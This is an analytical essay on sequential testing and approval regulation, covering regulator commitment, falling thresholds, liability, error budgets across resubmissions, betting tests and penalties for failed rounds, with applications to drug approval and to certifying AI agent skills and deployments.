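In the running example, approving a safe product gains 1 unit and approving an unsafe one loses 3. If each test takes 0.1 units from the statistician, it approves after two straight passes, when the probability of safety is 0.95, and gives up if the first test fails. If each test takes 0.03 units, it requires three straight passes, and it continues after a first failure but not after a second. Lowering the loss per test therefore moves the boundaries for approving and giving up further apart, as does raising the loss from a mistake. In QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules*, a decision-maker that loses 1.25 for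 each observation takes more of them when the loss from either error rises from 25 to 100.

Wald's statistician both pays for the tests and bears the consequences of mistakes. In approval regulation, the developer pays for the tests while the regulator cares about the mistakes, so the two want different boundaries.

### After a visible failure

If a product fails its first test and the regulator sees the result, the probability that the product is safe is 0.11. Of every 1,000 products, 450 are in this position. The next table shows what happens to them if the regulator approves a product after a given number of straight passes and permanently rejects it after a second failure. The table assumes that every developer keeps testing the same product and that the tests are independent.

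| Straight passes required | Probability of safety at approval | Safe products approved | Unsafe products approved | Regulator's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 45 | 80 | −195 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 40.5 | 16 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 36.5 | 3.2 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 32.8 | 0.6 | 30.9 |

Three passes take the product above the regulator's break-even point of 0.75, but the regulator would gain a little more by asking for four. The developer also has to be willing to run the tests. After one failure, its chance of three straight passes is about 9%, and trying for them takes 1.4 tests on average. It therefore continues only if approval is worth more than about 16 tests. For the developer to try for four passes, approval has to be worth about 20 tests.

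Suppose approval is worth 18 times the cost of a test to a developer. If the regulator requires four passes, the developer quits after the first failure and the regulator gains nothing. If it requires three, the developer continues. But once the developer has three passes, the regulator would prefer to require a fourth. The developer would agree to another test, since its chance of passing is now 84% and the cost of the earlier tests is already spent. A developer that expects this extra demand quits at the start, so the regulator does better if it can commit to stopping at three.

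When the developer can come back with more evidence, the regulator is tempted to ask for too much. This is the opposite of the commitment problem facing a regulator that decides only once, which is tempted to settle for a single pass.

### Three ways to divide the decision

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits Wald's problem between a developer and a regulator, with drug approval as the main application. The developer pays c per unit of testing time and receives a fixed benefit from approval, whether or not the product is safe. The regulator pays nothing for tests, gains from approving a safe product and loses from approving an unsafe one. Both discount future payoffs at the same rate.

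Evidence arrives continuously in their model. A running score x drifts up at speed μ if the product is safe and down at speed μ if it is unsafe, with random noise of variance ρ² per unit of time. If the starting probability of safety is q₀, the probability q after a score of x satisfies

ln[q/(1 − q)] = ln[q₀/(1 − q₀)] + 2μx/ρ².

The developer chooses the lower boundary, where it gives up, since nobody can force it to keep paying for tests. Its choice depends on the upper boundary, where the regulator approves. If the regulator demands more evidence, approval takes more testing and costs more, so the developer gives up sooner when results are bad. Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of setting the upper boundary.

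Under **developer authority**, the developer may apply only once, and the regulator must approve or refuse for good. The developer stops testing as soon as the probability of safety reaches the regulator's break-even point, because the regulator will then accept. This rule favours the developer, since the regulator cannot refuse and wait for better evidence. The regulator approves only when it is indifferent between approving and refusing, so on average it gains nothing from the developer's tests.

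Without commitment, the regulator can refuse approval and wait for more evidence. At the break-even point, it loses nothing by waiting, because approval has no net value to it. It therefore waits for a higher probability that the product is good, until the harm from delaying a good product outweighs the value of further evidence. The developer foresees this and gives up earlier than it would under developer authority.

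A regulator that can commit to a threshold announces it before testing starts. It sets the threshold lower than it would without commitment, but still above break-even. Lowering the threshold slightly from the no-commitment level does the regulator almost no harm, and it persuades the developer to test longer after bad results. The extra testing is a real gain for the regulator because the developer pays for it.

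The figures below come from applying Henry and Ottaviani's equations to a case modelled on the running example. In that case, approval is worth $100 million to the developer. A safe product brings the public $100 million and an unsafe one costs it $300 million, so approval again breaks even for the public when the probability of safety is 0.75. That probability starts at 0.5, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A typical year of testing multiplies the odds of safety by about 2.5 if the product is safe and divides them by about 2.5 if it is not.

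| Yearly cost of testing | Arrangement | Developer gives up at | Regulator approves at | Public's expected gain, $ million | Public and developer together, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | developer authority | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0 | 58 |
| $1 million | no commitment | 0.02 | 0.97 | 32 | 65 |
| $1 million | commitment | 0.02 | 0.97 | 32 | 65 |
| $10 million | developer authority | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0 | 46 |
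| $10 million | no commitment | 0.20 | 0.97 | 26 | 39 |
| $10 million | commitment | 0.17 | 0.95 | 27 | 43 |
| $33 million | developer authority | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0 | 28 |
| $33 million | no commitment | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| $33 million | commitment | 0.35 | 0.87 | 13 | 20 |

Committing to an approval threshold in advance is worth very little when testing is cheap, because the developer will test for a long time anyway. When testing costs $33 million a year and the starting probability of safety is 0.5, the developer tests only if the regulator commits. Without commitment, the regulator would not approve until the probability reached 0.96, and the developer would start testing only if it were already above 0.56. If the regulator promises to approve at 0.87, the developer is willing to start at 0.5.

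The promise encourages testing by setting a lower threshold than the regulator will later prefer, which also makes it hard to keep. When the probability reaches 0.87, the regulator would rather wait for 0.96, and the developer would keep testing if it did. The best threshold to promise also depends on when the regulator makes the promise. If the product looks better at the start, the regulator commits to a higher threshold, because it has less need to encourage testing and would lose more by approving too soon.

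Henry and Ottaviani see the three arrangements in the history of American drug regulation. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not ask for more research, an arrangement that resembles developer authority. A 1938 law let the FDA ask for more evidence, and amendments in 1962 let it set standards in advance. The mapping is plausible, but they use it to illustrate the theory and do not test it.

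Henry and Ottaviani note that the results still hold if the developer observes the test outcomes privately and proves them later, as long as the regulator knows how long the testing lasted. Without that knowledge, the problems of hidden testing return.

A developer might also try to gain by blurring the results or releasing them late. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025) found in *Best Garbling is No Garbling* that a sender who can do this, and can also choose when to stop testing, does at least as well by showing everything and choosing only when to stop. Blurring makes the time needed to persuade the regulator less predictable, which hurts a sender whose costs of delay rise at an increasing rate. The proof assumes that the sender has no inside knowledge of the product and cannot release stored evidence faster than testing would have produced it.

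### When developer authority is best

If testing and delay cost nothing, a committed regulator can wait until it knows whether a product is safe, and developer authority is clearly worse because it lets through too many unsafe products. Henry and Ottaviani show that developer authority becomes better when testing is expensive enough. In the table, commitment gives the larger combined gain when testing costs $1 million a year, and developer authority gives the larger gain at $10 million or more.

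The regulator ignores the developer's testing costs and its profit from approval, so it waits longer than would be best for both parties together. Its demands also make developers abandon some safe products. In the numerical case, adding the developer's $100 million to the public's gains and losses puts the break-even point at 0.5. By that measure, a threshold of 0.75 is already cautious, and one of 0.95 delays or prevents many approvals that would be worthwhile on balance.

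This conclusion depends on counting the developer's profit, including profit from selling an unsafe product. The public's gain is zero under developer authority at every testing cost, so a regulator responsible only for the public's safety has no reason to choose it. Henry and Ottaviani's result is better read as a warning that strict thresholds are expensive when tests are expensive than as a case for letting developers decide.

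The regulator might instead count everyone's gains and losses, including testing costs. Henry and Ottaviani find that such a regulator sometimes commits to a higher threshold than it would choose later. If the price of an approved drug is high, companies will test unpromising products for too long, and a high threshold discourages this. For the least promising products, the best threshold is high enough to prevent testing altogether. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the FDA's power to block human trials. Of 1,410 applications to begin such trials in 2013, the agency put 8.9% on hold and later authorised about half of those. So commitment can justify either a lower or a higher threshold, depending on whether the regulator wants more testing or less.

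### Thresholds that fall after bad results

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator commits to a single threshold. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, finds that the regulator can do better with a rule that depends on how the testing has gone. When the developer is about to quit under a fixed threshold, it would continue if the threshold were lower, and the regulator would still gain from approving at a somewhat lower level.

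In the running example, suppose the regulator sets a threshold of 0.95, which a product reaches with two straight passes. After a first failure, three passes bring the probability only to 0.92, so the developer needs four. If approval is worth 18 times the cost of a test, the developer quits. By lowering the threshold to 0.92 for products that have failed once, the regulator keeps the developer testing and gains about 27 units per 1,000 products. Products that pass at the start still face the 0.95 threshold.

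McClellan's best rule does this continuously:

1. The threshold stays fixed until the evidence is so bad that the developer would quit.
2. Each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator reduces the threshold just enough to keep the developer going.
3. If the results improve, the threshold stays where it is and does not rise again.
4. If the evidence falls to a fixed floor, the regulator stops making concessions and lets the developer quit.

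The regulator needs to track only the current evidence and the worst point that evidence has reached. In this version, unlike in Henry and Ottaviani's, the best thresholds do not depend on how promising the product looked at the start.

As a result, products that take more rounds to win approval are more often unsafe. In the example, about 5% of the products approved after two straight passes are unsafe, compared with 8% of those approved after a failure and three passes. Under a fixed threshold in McClellan's model, the error rate would be the same for quick and slow approvals. A higher error rate among slow approvals therefore does not necessarily mean that the regulator was careless.

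McClellan uses the result to explain why drug companies often run another trial after a failed one and win approval if it succeeds. Holding the second trial to the same standard as the first lowers the overall threshold, because the second trial starts from worse evidence. The threshold can fall too low. In the running example, if two passes are enough both at the start and after a failure, the regulator approves at 0.72 and loses 7.5 units. Using the same standard for each attempt is safe only if the full record, including the failure, still clears the break-even point.

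It is less clear how much this rule depends on commitment. In Henry and Ottaviani's no-commitment case, both parties can respond only to the current probability of safety, so past promises have no force. McClellan finds that when behaviour can depend on the history, some equilibrium without commitment produces the same outcome as his best rule. He also argues that the FDA can keep its promises because it reviews so many drugs, and breaking a promise would affect how companies behave in future. A new regulator with few applicants would have less reputation to protect, though this is an inference from his argument.

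So far we have assumed that the developer and the regulator start with the same information. If the developer already knows something about the product, a lower threshold for promising products tempts every developer to say that its product is promising. McClellan's solution is a fast track. A confident developer can choose a low initial threshold, but if its results fall below a set line, the threshold jumps to a stricter level and comes down only slowly. A developer with doubts about its product expects its results to fall below that line, so the fast track attracts it less. Unlike the simpler rule, the fast track requires the regulator to commit to it.

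When developers know things about their products that the regulator doesn't, higher testing costs can also help the regulator, because developers with doubtful products are less willing to pay them. A related approach is to set thresholds and fees that keep unsafe developers from applying at all. McClellan compares his fast track to FDA programmes that offer lower standards of evidence and can remove a drug after poor results. The two are only loosely similar, because the FDA admits drugs to these programmes because they might meet a serious medical need, not because the company is confident.

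The regulator could also keep the threshold fixed and pay part of the cost of testing. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a refund of a share of testing costs that the developer receives only if the product wins approval. In the running example, the developer that values approval at the cost of 18 tests would quit if it needed four passes after a failure. A refund of half the cost of all five tests would raise the value of approval to 20.5 tests, so the developer would continue. The regulator would keep its stricter standard but would need funding for the refunds.

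In simulations with data on antibiotics, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that their scheme could raise social benefit by more than 35% over a standard trial without stages. Some of that gain may come from testing in stages rather than from the refund. The regulator in their model also limits the overall chance of a false approval but does not weigh the harm from each one, so the 35% is not directly comparable with the gains in the earlier tables.

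### Approval with later withdrawal and liability

All of these thresholds are for permanent approvals. If the regulator can withdraw an unsafe product later, a false approval does less damage and the threshold can be lower. Suppose withdrawal halves the loss from an unsafe product in the running example, from 3 units to 1.5. The break-even point falls from 0.75 to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and two passes after a visible failure are then enough for approval. This calculation leaves out mistaken withdrawals of safe products.

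In *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model two stages. Before release, the developer pays for tests, as in the earlier model. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but an unsafe product harms the public for as long as it stays on the market. The ideal policy has three boundaries, at which testing stops in failure, the product goes on sale, and the product comes off the market. The regulator can try to reach them by approving products, ordering withdrawals, or making the developer pay for harm (liability).

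The best combination depends on how much a safe product benefits people other than the developer:

- If the developer captures the whole benefit of a safe product, liability for the full harm is enough. The developer then has the same interests as society, and there is no need for an approval threshold.
- If others receive a modest share of the benefit, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal boundaries at their ideal levels. It should use some liability to discourage the developer from testing doubtful products for too long.
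- If others receive a large share, the developer tests too little even without liability. The regulator should then drop liability and set more lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal.

Liability and withdrawal affect testing differently even when they take a product off the market at the same moment. A developer that faces liability expects to pay for the whole time that an unsafe product is on sale, while one that faces only withdrawal keeps its earlier profits. Liability therefore makes a developer give up on testing sooner than it would if it faced only withdrawal.

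Henry and colleagues compare these predictions with existing industries. They argue that aircraft certification in the United States is lenient and relies heavily on liability. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification, and an official audit found that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Liability is rare for drugs, where they think the wider benefits are larger, but drug approval is long and strict, which does not fit the prediction of lenient standards well. To explain this, they point to weak monitoring after approval and suggest that research subsidies may reduce the need for leniency. Two crashes led to the grounding of the 737 MAX, so the aircraft example shows at most what regulators do, not that the arrangement works well.

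The model assumes that test results are public, that the regulator serves society as a whole, and that the developer earns the same from a safe product as from an unsafe one until it pays damages or leaves the market. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that industry can capture a specialised regulator, which would weaken the case for relying on its approval decisions. They also cite earlier work emphasising that liability deters less when those who cause harm can escape being sued.

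Withdrawal may also be expensive. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) examined activities that are expensive to undo and worked out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. A lower approval threshold is justified only if withdrawal can prevent much of the harm. It cannot if the harm comes from a single accident soon after release, or if the developer has no way to take the product back. This implies that when an AI developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the regulator should set the threshold as if approval were permanent, because the developer cannot take the model back.

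## How repeated attempts raise the rate of false approvals

Many approval procedures judge each submission on its own against the same standard and let a refused developer try again, so an unsafe product gets a new chance of passing in every round. A regulator that adds every new result to a complete record already accounts for repeated attempts, because old failures still count.

### The repeated-attempt formula

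Let a be the probability that an unsafe product wrongly passes one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the product fails all n of them with probability (1 − a)^n, so it passes at least once with probability

1 − (1 − a)^n.

In the running example, a is 0.2, so an unsafe product has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. With a stricter test, an unsafe product needs more attempts on average to pass, but each additional attempt still raises its overall chance of approval.

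| Error rate per attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 20 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a test helps the developer less than the formula implies if the test tends to give the same result each time, and more if the developer learns from each failure how to make an unsafe product look better. But the overall chance of a false approval can never exceed the sum of the error rates at the separate attempts, provided that each rate holds regardless of earlier results.

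### Dividing an error budget

If attempt k has probability a_k of wrongly approving an unsafe product, the product is never approved with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)… With unlimited attempts, this probability stays above zero only if the error rates have a finite sum. A constant error rate has an infinite sum, however small it is. The sum is also infinite if the rate is 5% divided by the attempt number (5%, 2.5%, 1.7% and so on), although an unsafe product would then need more than half a million attempts for an even chance of approval.

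The regulator therefore has to fix the total chance of a false approval first, as an error budget, and divide it among the attempts. It could allow three attempts and give each a third of the budget. If it doesn't want to limit the number of attempts, the shares have to shrink quickly enough that their sum stays within the budget. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, make the share of attempt k proportional to 1/k^1.6. The next table applies their schedule to the running example with a budget of 5%. At each attempt the developer has to produce a required number of consecutive passes, and a single failure ends the attempt.

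| Attempt | Error rate allowed | Straight passes required | Chance that an unsafe product succeeds | Chance that a safe product succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 3 | 0.8% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.72% | 4 | 0.16% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 4 | 0.16% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.055% | 5 | 0.03% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.018% | 6 | 0.006% | 53% |

An unsafe product has a 1.8% chance of being approved within 20 attempts, and about a 2% chance if its developer never gives up. If every attempt required three straight passes, those chances would be 15% and 100%. Safe products are little affected, since 91% of them are approved within two attempts.

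An error budget limits how often unsafe products win approval, but not the share of approved products that are unsafe. That share also depends on how many safe products developers submit. If only one product in 1,000 were safe, a product that passed three times in a row would still have an 8% probability of being safe.

### Betting tests

A developer can also make repeated attempts within a single round by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look good. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports a simulation in which 100 interim looks at the data produced false positives in 37.6% of studies. With most standard tests, a researcher who keeps looking will eventually get a false positive. Statistical methods called betting tests remain valid however often someone looks.

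Imagine that a gambler stakes $1 on the product in the running example being safe. A pass multiplies the stake by 4.5, and a failure cuts it to an eighth. These are the factors by which the two results change the odds of safety. If the product is unsafe, the stake is worth on average

0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1

dollar after one test, so the bet is fair. If the product is safe, the average is about $4.06. The payout is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the product is unsafe. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe an e-value as a bet that someone who believes the hypothesis under test would be willing to sell for $1.

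The gambler now bets the whole balance on each new test. The running balance is an e-process. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20. If the product is unsafe, every bet is fair, so no stopping rule can raise the average balance above the original $1. Because the balance can't fall below zero, reaching $20 more than 5% of the time would push the average above $1. The probability of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the testing goes on and whatever makes the gambler stop. This is Ville's inequality. In general, if the product is unsafe, the probability that the balance ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α.

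The same argument shows why a complete record limits false approvals. In the running example, the odds of safety start at 1, so they always equal the gambler's balance. The regulator approves at odds of 3, which an unsafe product can reach at most a third of the time. The actual figure is about 21%, even with unlimited testing, compared with 20% for a single test.

The result of a betting test also doesn't depend on what the tester had planned. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a coin that lands heads seven times in eight flips, with the only tail on the third flip. The p-value, the standard measure of surprise, is 0.035 if the experimenter had planned eight flips and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the flips count as evidence of bias only under the first plan. A gambler who bets as if the coin lands heads 80% of the time turns $1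 into about $10.70 under either plan.

This flexibility can require more testing. Chettupalli and Dingari compared a betting test with a fixed-length test of 137 trials, each with an 80% chance of detecting a moderate improvement. The betting test took 148 trials on average when there was a moderate improvement and 227 when there was none. For large improvements, it could finish sooner than the fixed-length test.

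Ramdas and Wang warn that betting tests don't work if someone removes early failures from the data or reports only the best of several batches. They therefore don't work with hidden testing either, or if the developer can restart with a new dollar after each failure. In *Evidence-Gated Research* (2026), a simulated research system repeatedly used a valid test of this kind without correcting for the repetition. After 500 steps, the probability that it had adopted at least one useless change was 0.999.

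If the developer resubmits the same product, the regulator can carry the old balance forward. Ramdas and Wang show that this remains valid even when the first study's result prompted the second study. If the product has changed, the old balance is evidence about an old version. Multiplying the balances would show at most that some version was safe, not necessarily the latest one. Each new version therefore needs a new dollar and a higher target. On the schedule in the table, the target is about $46 for the first attempt, $139 for the second and $5,500 for the twentieth.

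### Resubmitted skills for AI agents

Chettupalli and Dingari designed their schedule for public registries of skills for AI agents. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task requires it. One directory advertises more than 276,000 skills. Skill authors correspond to developers and the registry to the regulator, although the registry checks whether a skill helps, not whether it is safe.

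In the exam, an agent attempts a series of newly generated tasks, each once with the skill and once without it. The balance of a bet on the skill rises when the agent does better with the skill and falls when it does worse. The registry admits the skill if the balance reaches the target. A second bet, against the skill, ends the exam if the skill looks very unlikely to pass.

In simulations, a betting exam with a nominal error rate of 5% admitted a useless skill 12.7% of the time within five attempts and 42.4% within 20. The exam was stricter than its nominal rate, since the repeated-attempt formula gives 64% after 20 attempts for a constant error rate of 5%, and 42.4% for one of 2.7%. A registry that kept re-checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval admitted the useless skill within 20 attempts 98.1% of the time. When the attempts shared one 5% error budget, the betting exam admitted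 it 2.4% of the time.

Chettupalli and Dingari also ran the exam on two live models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. They resubmitted one refused placebo, a text with none of the useful instructions, five times, and the exam refused it every time. In another line of attempts, the exam admitted a helpful skill that followed a failed placebo. This took 28 tasks with Haiku and 29 with Nemotron, even though the exam's error rate was only 0.24%. These runs show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to check its error rate, which rests on proofs and simulations.

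The budget controls the total error rate only if each exam has the error rate the registry assumes. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a registry that compared new results obtained with a skill to stored results from an earlier, weaker version of the model. Every test they tried admitted useless skills 65% to 99% of the time, and the betting test they recommend did so 66% of the time. A regulator that compares a new product with old figures could make the same mistake, and no error budget would correct it.

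### What the protection costs an honest developer

Honest developers sometimes need several attempts too, and the budget makes the later ones harder. Chettupalli and Dingari work out how much extra testing this requires:

1. When a product is good, each test raises the logarithm of the balance by some average amount K. Reaching a target of 1/a therefore takes about ln(1/a)/K tests.
2. If attempt k receives a share q_k of the budget α, its target is 1/(αq_k). Reaching it takes about [ln(1/α) + ln(1/q_k)]/K tests.
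3. The term ln(1/q_k)/K is the cost of protection against resubmission. Suppose an honest developer's first good version arrives at attempt k with probability π_k. The average cost is then the sum of π_k ln(1/q_k), divided by K.
4. This average is lowest when the shares match the probabilities, so that q_k = π_k. The sum is then the entropy of the number of attempts, a standard measure of uncertainty.

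The entropy is zero if everyone knows which attempt will contain the good version, and ln N if N attempts are equally likely. In the running example, K is about 1.15 for a safe product, so reaching a 5% error rate takes about 2.6 tests. Protection against repeated attempts adds about 1.2 tests if the good version is equally likely to arrive at any of four attempts. Among the real skills that Chettupalli and Dingari analysed, the median helpful one needed about 49 tasks without protection. When the number of attempts authors need follows a standard geometric distribution with a mean of three, protection added a minimum of 31 tasks, and the 1/k^1.6 schedule added 35.

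If the regulator guesses the probabilities wrongly, honest developers need more tests, but the limit on false approvals still holds. The number of tasks required also grows slowly with the number of attempts. For the median skill, the twentieth attempt took 79 more tasks than the first. If the registry had halved the allowed error rate after each attempt, it would have taken over 200 more.

The protection added almost no burden in a busy registry, because the registry also limited the share of useless skills among all those admitted. After the first 50 exams, this limit was the stricter of the two more than 99% of the time. A regulator with only a few applicants might well have no such limit, and its developers would then bear the full burden of the protection.

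Chettupalli and Dingari's proof that no method needs fewer test tasks applies only to exams fixed before the first attempt. A regulator that carried evidence from one version to the next might do better. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses its version before seeing the test tasks. In one simulation, developers who could look at the tasks of three exams and pick the quickest used up to 39% fewer tasks than the proof's minimum. That minimum covers only the exam of the helpful version. In another simulation, with three attempts on average, the useless versions used 758 tasks and the helpful one used 470.

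The exam also relies on an honest examiner, because one who leaks the secret behind the hidden tasks lets the author prepare for them. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest dividing the secret among several independent examiners but do not analyse this remedy.

### When the exam cannot get longer

A developer can meet a higher target only by running more tests. If the number of tests is fixed, the regulator refuses more good products as the allowed error rate shrinks. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) compared three ways of setting the error rate by simulating AI deployments that went through certification 24 times, with a 400-task audit each time. An acceptable deployment failed on 2% of tasks, and an unacceptable one failed on 5%.

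| Rule for the error rate | Simulated histories with at least one false approval | Acceptable deployments approved |
|---|---|---|
| Halve it after each audit | 1% | 21% |
| Use 5% every time | 23% | 94% |
| Spend from a budget that each approval partly refills | 34% | 92% |

Under the halving rule, the first audit allows 11 failures in 400 tasks and the fifteenth allows only two. An acceptable deployment averages eight failures, so it has almost no chance of passing by the fifteenth audit.

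The refillable budget, which statisticians call alpha-investing, limits the share of approvals that are false, but not the chance of any false approval. That share was below 3% in the simulation, and deVadoss says it is arguably what a regulator cares about. Limiting this share seems reasonable for a large number of minor deployments, but it is a poor choice if a single false approval could do very great harm, because about a third of the simulated histories contained one.

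### New test items or a reused test set

So far the developer has faced new test items at each attempt. If the regulator reuses items, every score reveals something about them. A developer could make many small random changes and keep the ones that raise the score. The final product would fit the test without being any safer.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way to protect a reused test set. The method keeps a hidden set of data, called a reusable holdout, and compares results on it with results on the developer's training data. It adds random noise to limit what each answer reveals, and it stops answering once a fixed budget runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the hidden set.

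The other method is a competition leaderboard described in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). It publishes a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the competitor sees the old score again and learns very little. For k submissions and n test items, the error in the published score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). If the organiser publishes every score, the error can grow with the square root of k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply that error by ten, but would raise the Ladder's error limit by only about a quarter. However, halving the Ladder's limit takes eight times as many test items.

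Reuse often does less harm than these worst cases suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 100 competitions that found little severe overfitting. However, a developer seeking a valuable approval may try harder than those competitors did.

Using new tasks avoids the leak altogether. In Chettupalli and Dingari's procedure, the registry first records a digital fingerprint of the skill. The examiner then commits to a secret number, and a computer combines it with a public random number generated after the commitment. The result determines the tasks. This prevents the author from tailoring the skill to the tasks and the examiner from choosing tasks that favour or harm a skill. In one live study, a skill that contained the answers to 300 public examples gave the agent no advantage.

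This approach requires a program that can produce and grade as many tasks as the exam needs. Including a copy of that program in a skill is still a way to cheat. For safety properties that only experts can judge, the regulator may have to reuse a limited set of items and restrict what the developer learns from each attempt. New items also don't change the role of luck, so the regulator still needs an error budget.

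### Which products share a budget

A developer that changes its product after a refusal will prefer to call the changed version a new product, because a new product gets a full error budget.

The regulator needs a narrow definition of the product for deciding what an approval covers, and a broad one for counting attempts. deVadoss identifies an AI deployment by a fingerprint of its full configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools and memory. Any change produces a new fingerprint and ends the old approval. This makes sense for approvals, because evidence about one configuration may not apply to another. But if the error budget used the same definition, a developer could get a new budget by changing one word of the instructions.

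Chettupalli and Dingari link resubmissions by the author's identity, the type of task and the similarity of the skills. They describe the exact rule as a policy choice that statistics can't settle. Their registry counts an attempt as soon as the examiner commits to an exam, so abandoning a disappointing exam still uses up an attempt. After an admission, later versions continue the same count and have to improve on the admitted version.

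When the regulator is unsure whether a product is a resubmission, it is usually better to link it to the earlier one. Linking a genuinely new product by mistake makes its exam a little harder. In the running example, a second attempt requires four straight passes instead of three, a difference of about 18 tasks for the median skill. Failing to link a resubmission gives an unsafe product the whole budget again, and a developer can exploit this repeatedly. The argument for linking is weaker when the exam can't get longer, as in deVadoss's audits, because the regulator may then refuse a safe product over a mistaken link.

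The regulator can avoid judging how similar products are by giving each firm a single budget for all its products. deVadoss shows that the firm can divide this budget as it likes without raising the total probability of a false approval, so splitting one product into several would gain it nothing. A firm with ten products and a 5% budget might allow 0.5% for each, which in the running example would require about two more tests per product.

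A firm-wide budget works only if the regulator knows which firm is behind each application. Blum and Hardt's simplest leaderboard assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. The registry that Chettupalli and Dingari propose has the same weakness, since an author can start a new line of attempts under a new identity. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest verifying identities or requiring a deposit.

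## How large a penalty for a failed round must be

An error budget limits how often unsafe products win approval, but a developer with an unsafe product may still apply, because even a small chance of passing justifies the cost if a round is cheap and approval is valuable. The regulator can deter such applications by charging for each failed round. The penalty below is a fine, but the same arithmetic applies to delay, lost access and bad publicity if the developer can put a price on them.

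### When a round is worth submitting

Suppose a product passes a round with probability p. Approval is worth V to the developer, each round costs c, and each failed round brings a fine F. A submission then gains the developer, on average,

pV − c − (1 − p)F,

and the developer submits if this is positive. That is the same as requiring a pass probability above (c + F)/(V + F).

Let V be 100 and c be 5, with the pass rates of the running example. A developer that knows its product is unsafe passes 20% of the time, so without a fine it gains 15 per round on average. Because it fails the other 80% of the time, the fine F must exceed 15/0.8 = 18.75 to make applying unprofitable. A developer that knows its product is safe gains 85 per round without a fine and fails only 10% of the time, so it keeps applying until the fine reaches 850. Any fine between 18.75 and 850 therefore deters the unsafe developer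 but not the safe one.

The lower figure is the same if the unsafe developer plans to keep applying until it is approved. It would need five rounds on average, four of them failures, so it would expect to pay 25 + 4F for an approval worth 100.

If every developer knew whether its product was safe, a fine in this range would deter all those with unsafe products. Only the developers of the 500 safe products in every 1,000 would apply, and all of them would eventually pass. The only developers to pay the fine would be those whose safe products failed a round by chance.

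A fine of F for a failed round is equivalent to a deposit of F that the developer pays with its application and gets back on approval. Entry then costs c + F and success is worth V + F, so results about entry fees also apply to fines.

### Developers that learn from failure

Most developers are unsure whether their products are safe. Suppose a developer starts with a 0.5 probability that its product is. As with hidden tests, its chance of passing falls from 0.55 to 0.28 after one failure and to 0.21 after two. If the regulator judges each round only on that round's test, a single pass wins approval regardless of earlier failures. The developer then only has to consider whether the next round is worth its cost, because if it isn't, no later round will be.

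With no fine, a round is worth submitting if the chance of passing is above 5%. The developer's chance never falls below 20%, so it never stops submitting. A fine of 25 raises the required chance to 24%, and the developer stops after two failures. A fine of 40 raises it to 32%, and the developer stops after one.

| Fine | Rounds before the developer gives up | Safe products approved | Unsafe products approved | Regulator's net gain |
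|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 18.75 | it never gives up | 500 | 500 | −1,000 |
| 18.75 to 20.4 | 3 or more | about 500 | 244 or more | −233 or worse |
| 20.4 to 31.5 | 2 | 495 | 180 | −45 |
| 31.5 to 111 | 1 | 450 | 100 | 150 |
| above 111 | it never applies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fine of 19 would keep out a developer that knew its product was unsafe, but it is far too low for developers that are unsure. Unsure developers know no more than the regulator, so the regulator learns nothing from their decision to apply. This is why even the best fine in the table only restores the result of one honest test per product.

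The regulator can also work out a fine that makes every pass trustworthy. It wants a submission only if a pass would bring the probability of safety to 0.75. For that, the probability before the test has to be at least 0.4, which means a 0.48 chance of passing. A developer with exactly that chance breaks even when the fine is

(0.48 × 100 − 5) / 0.52 ≈ 83.

At this fine, a developer applies only if it estimates the probability of safety at 0.4 or more, taking into account its hidden tests and any earlier refusals. A pass in any round therefore supports a probability of safety of at least 0.75. A regulator that cannot match new submissions to old failures could use the fine instead of a record of past failures. The fine also treats repairs correctly, because the developer reapplies only if the repair had at least about a one-in-three chance of working, which is the break-even point found earlier.

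This result is inferred from the submission condition and depends on strong assumptions. The regulator must know what approval is worth to the developer. The developer must judge its own product without wishful thinking, and it must be unable to prepare for the official test.

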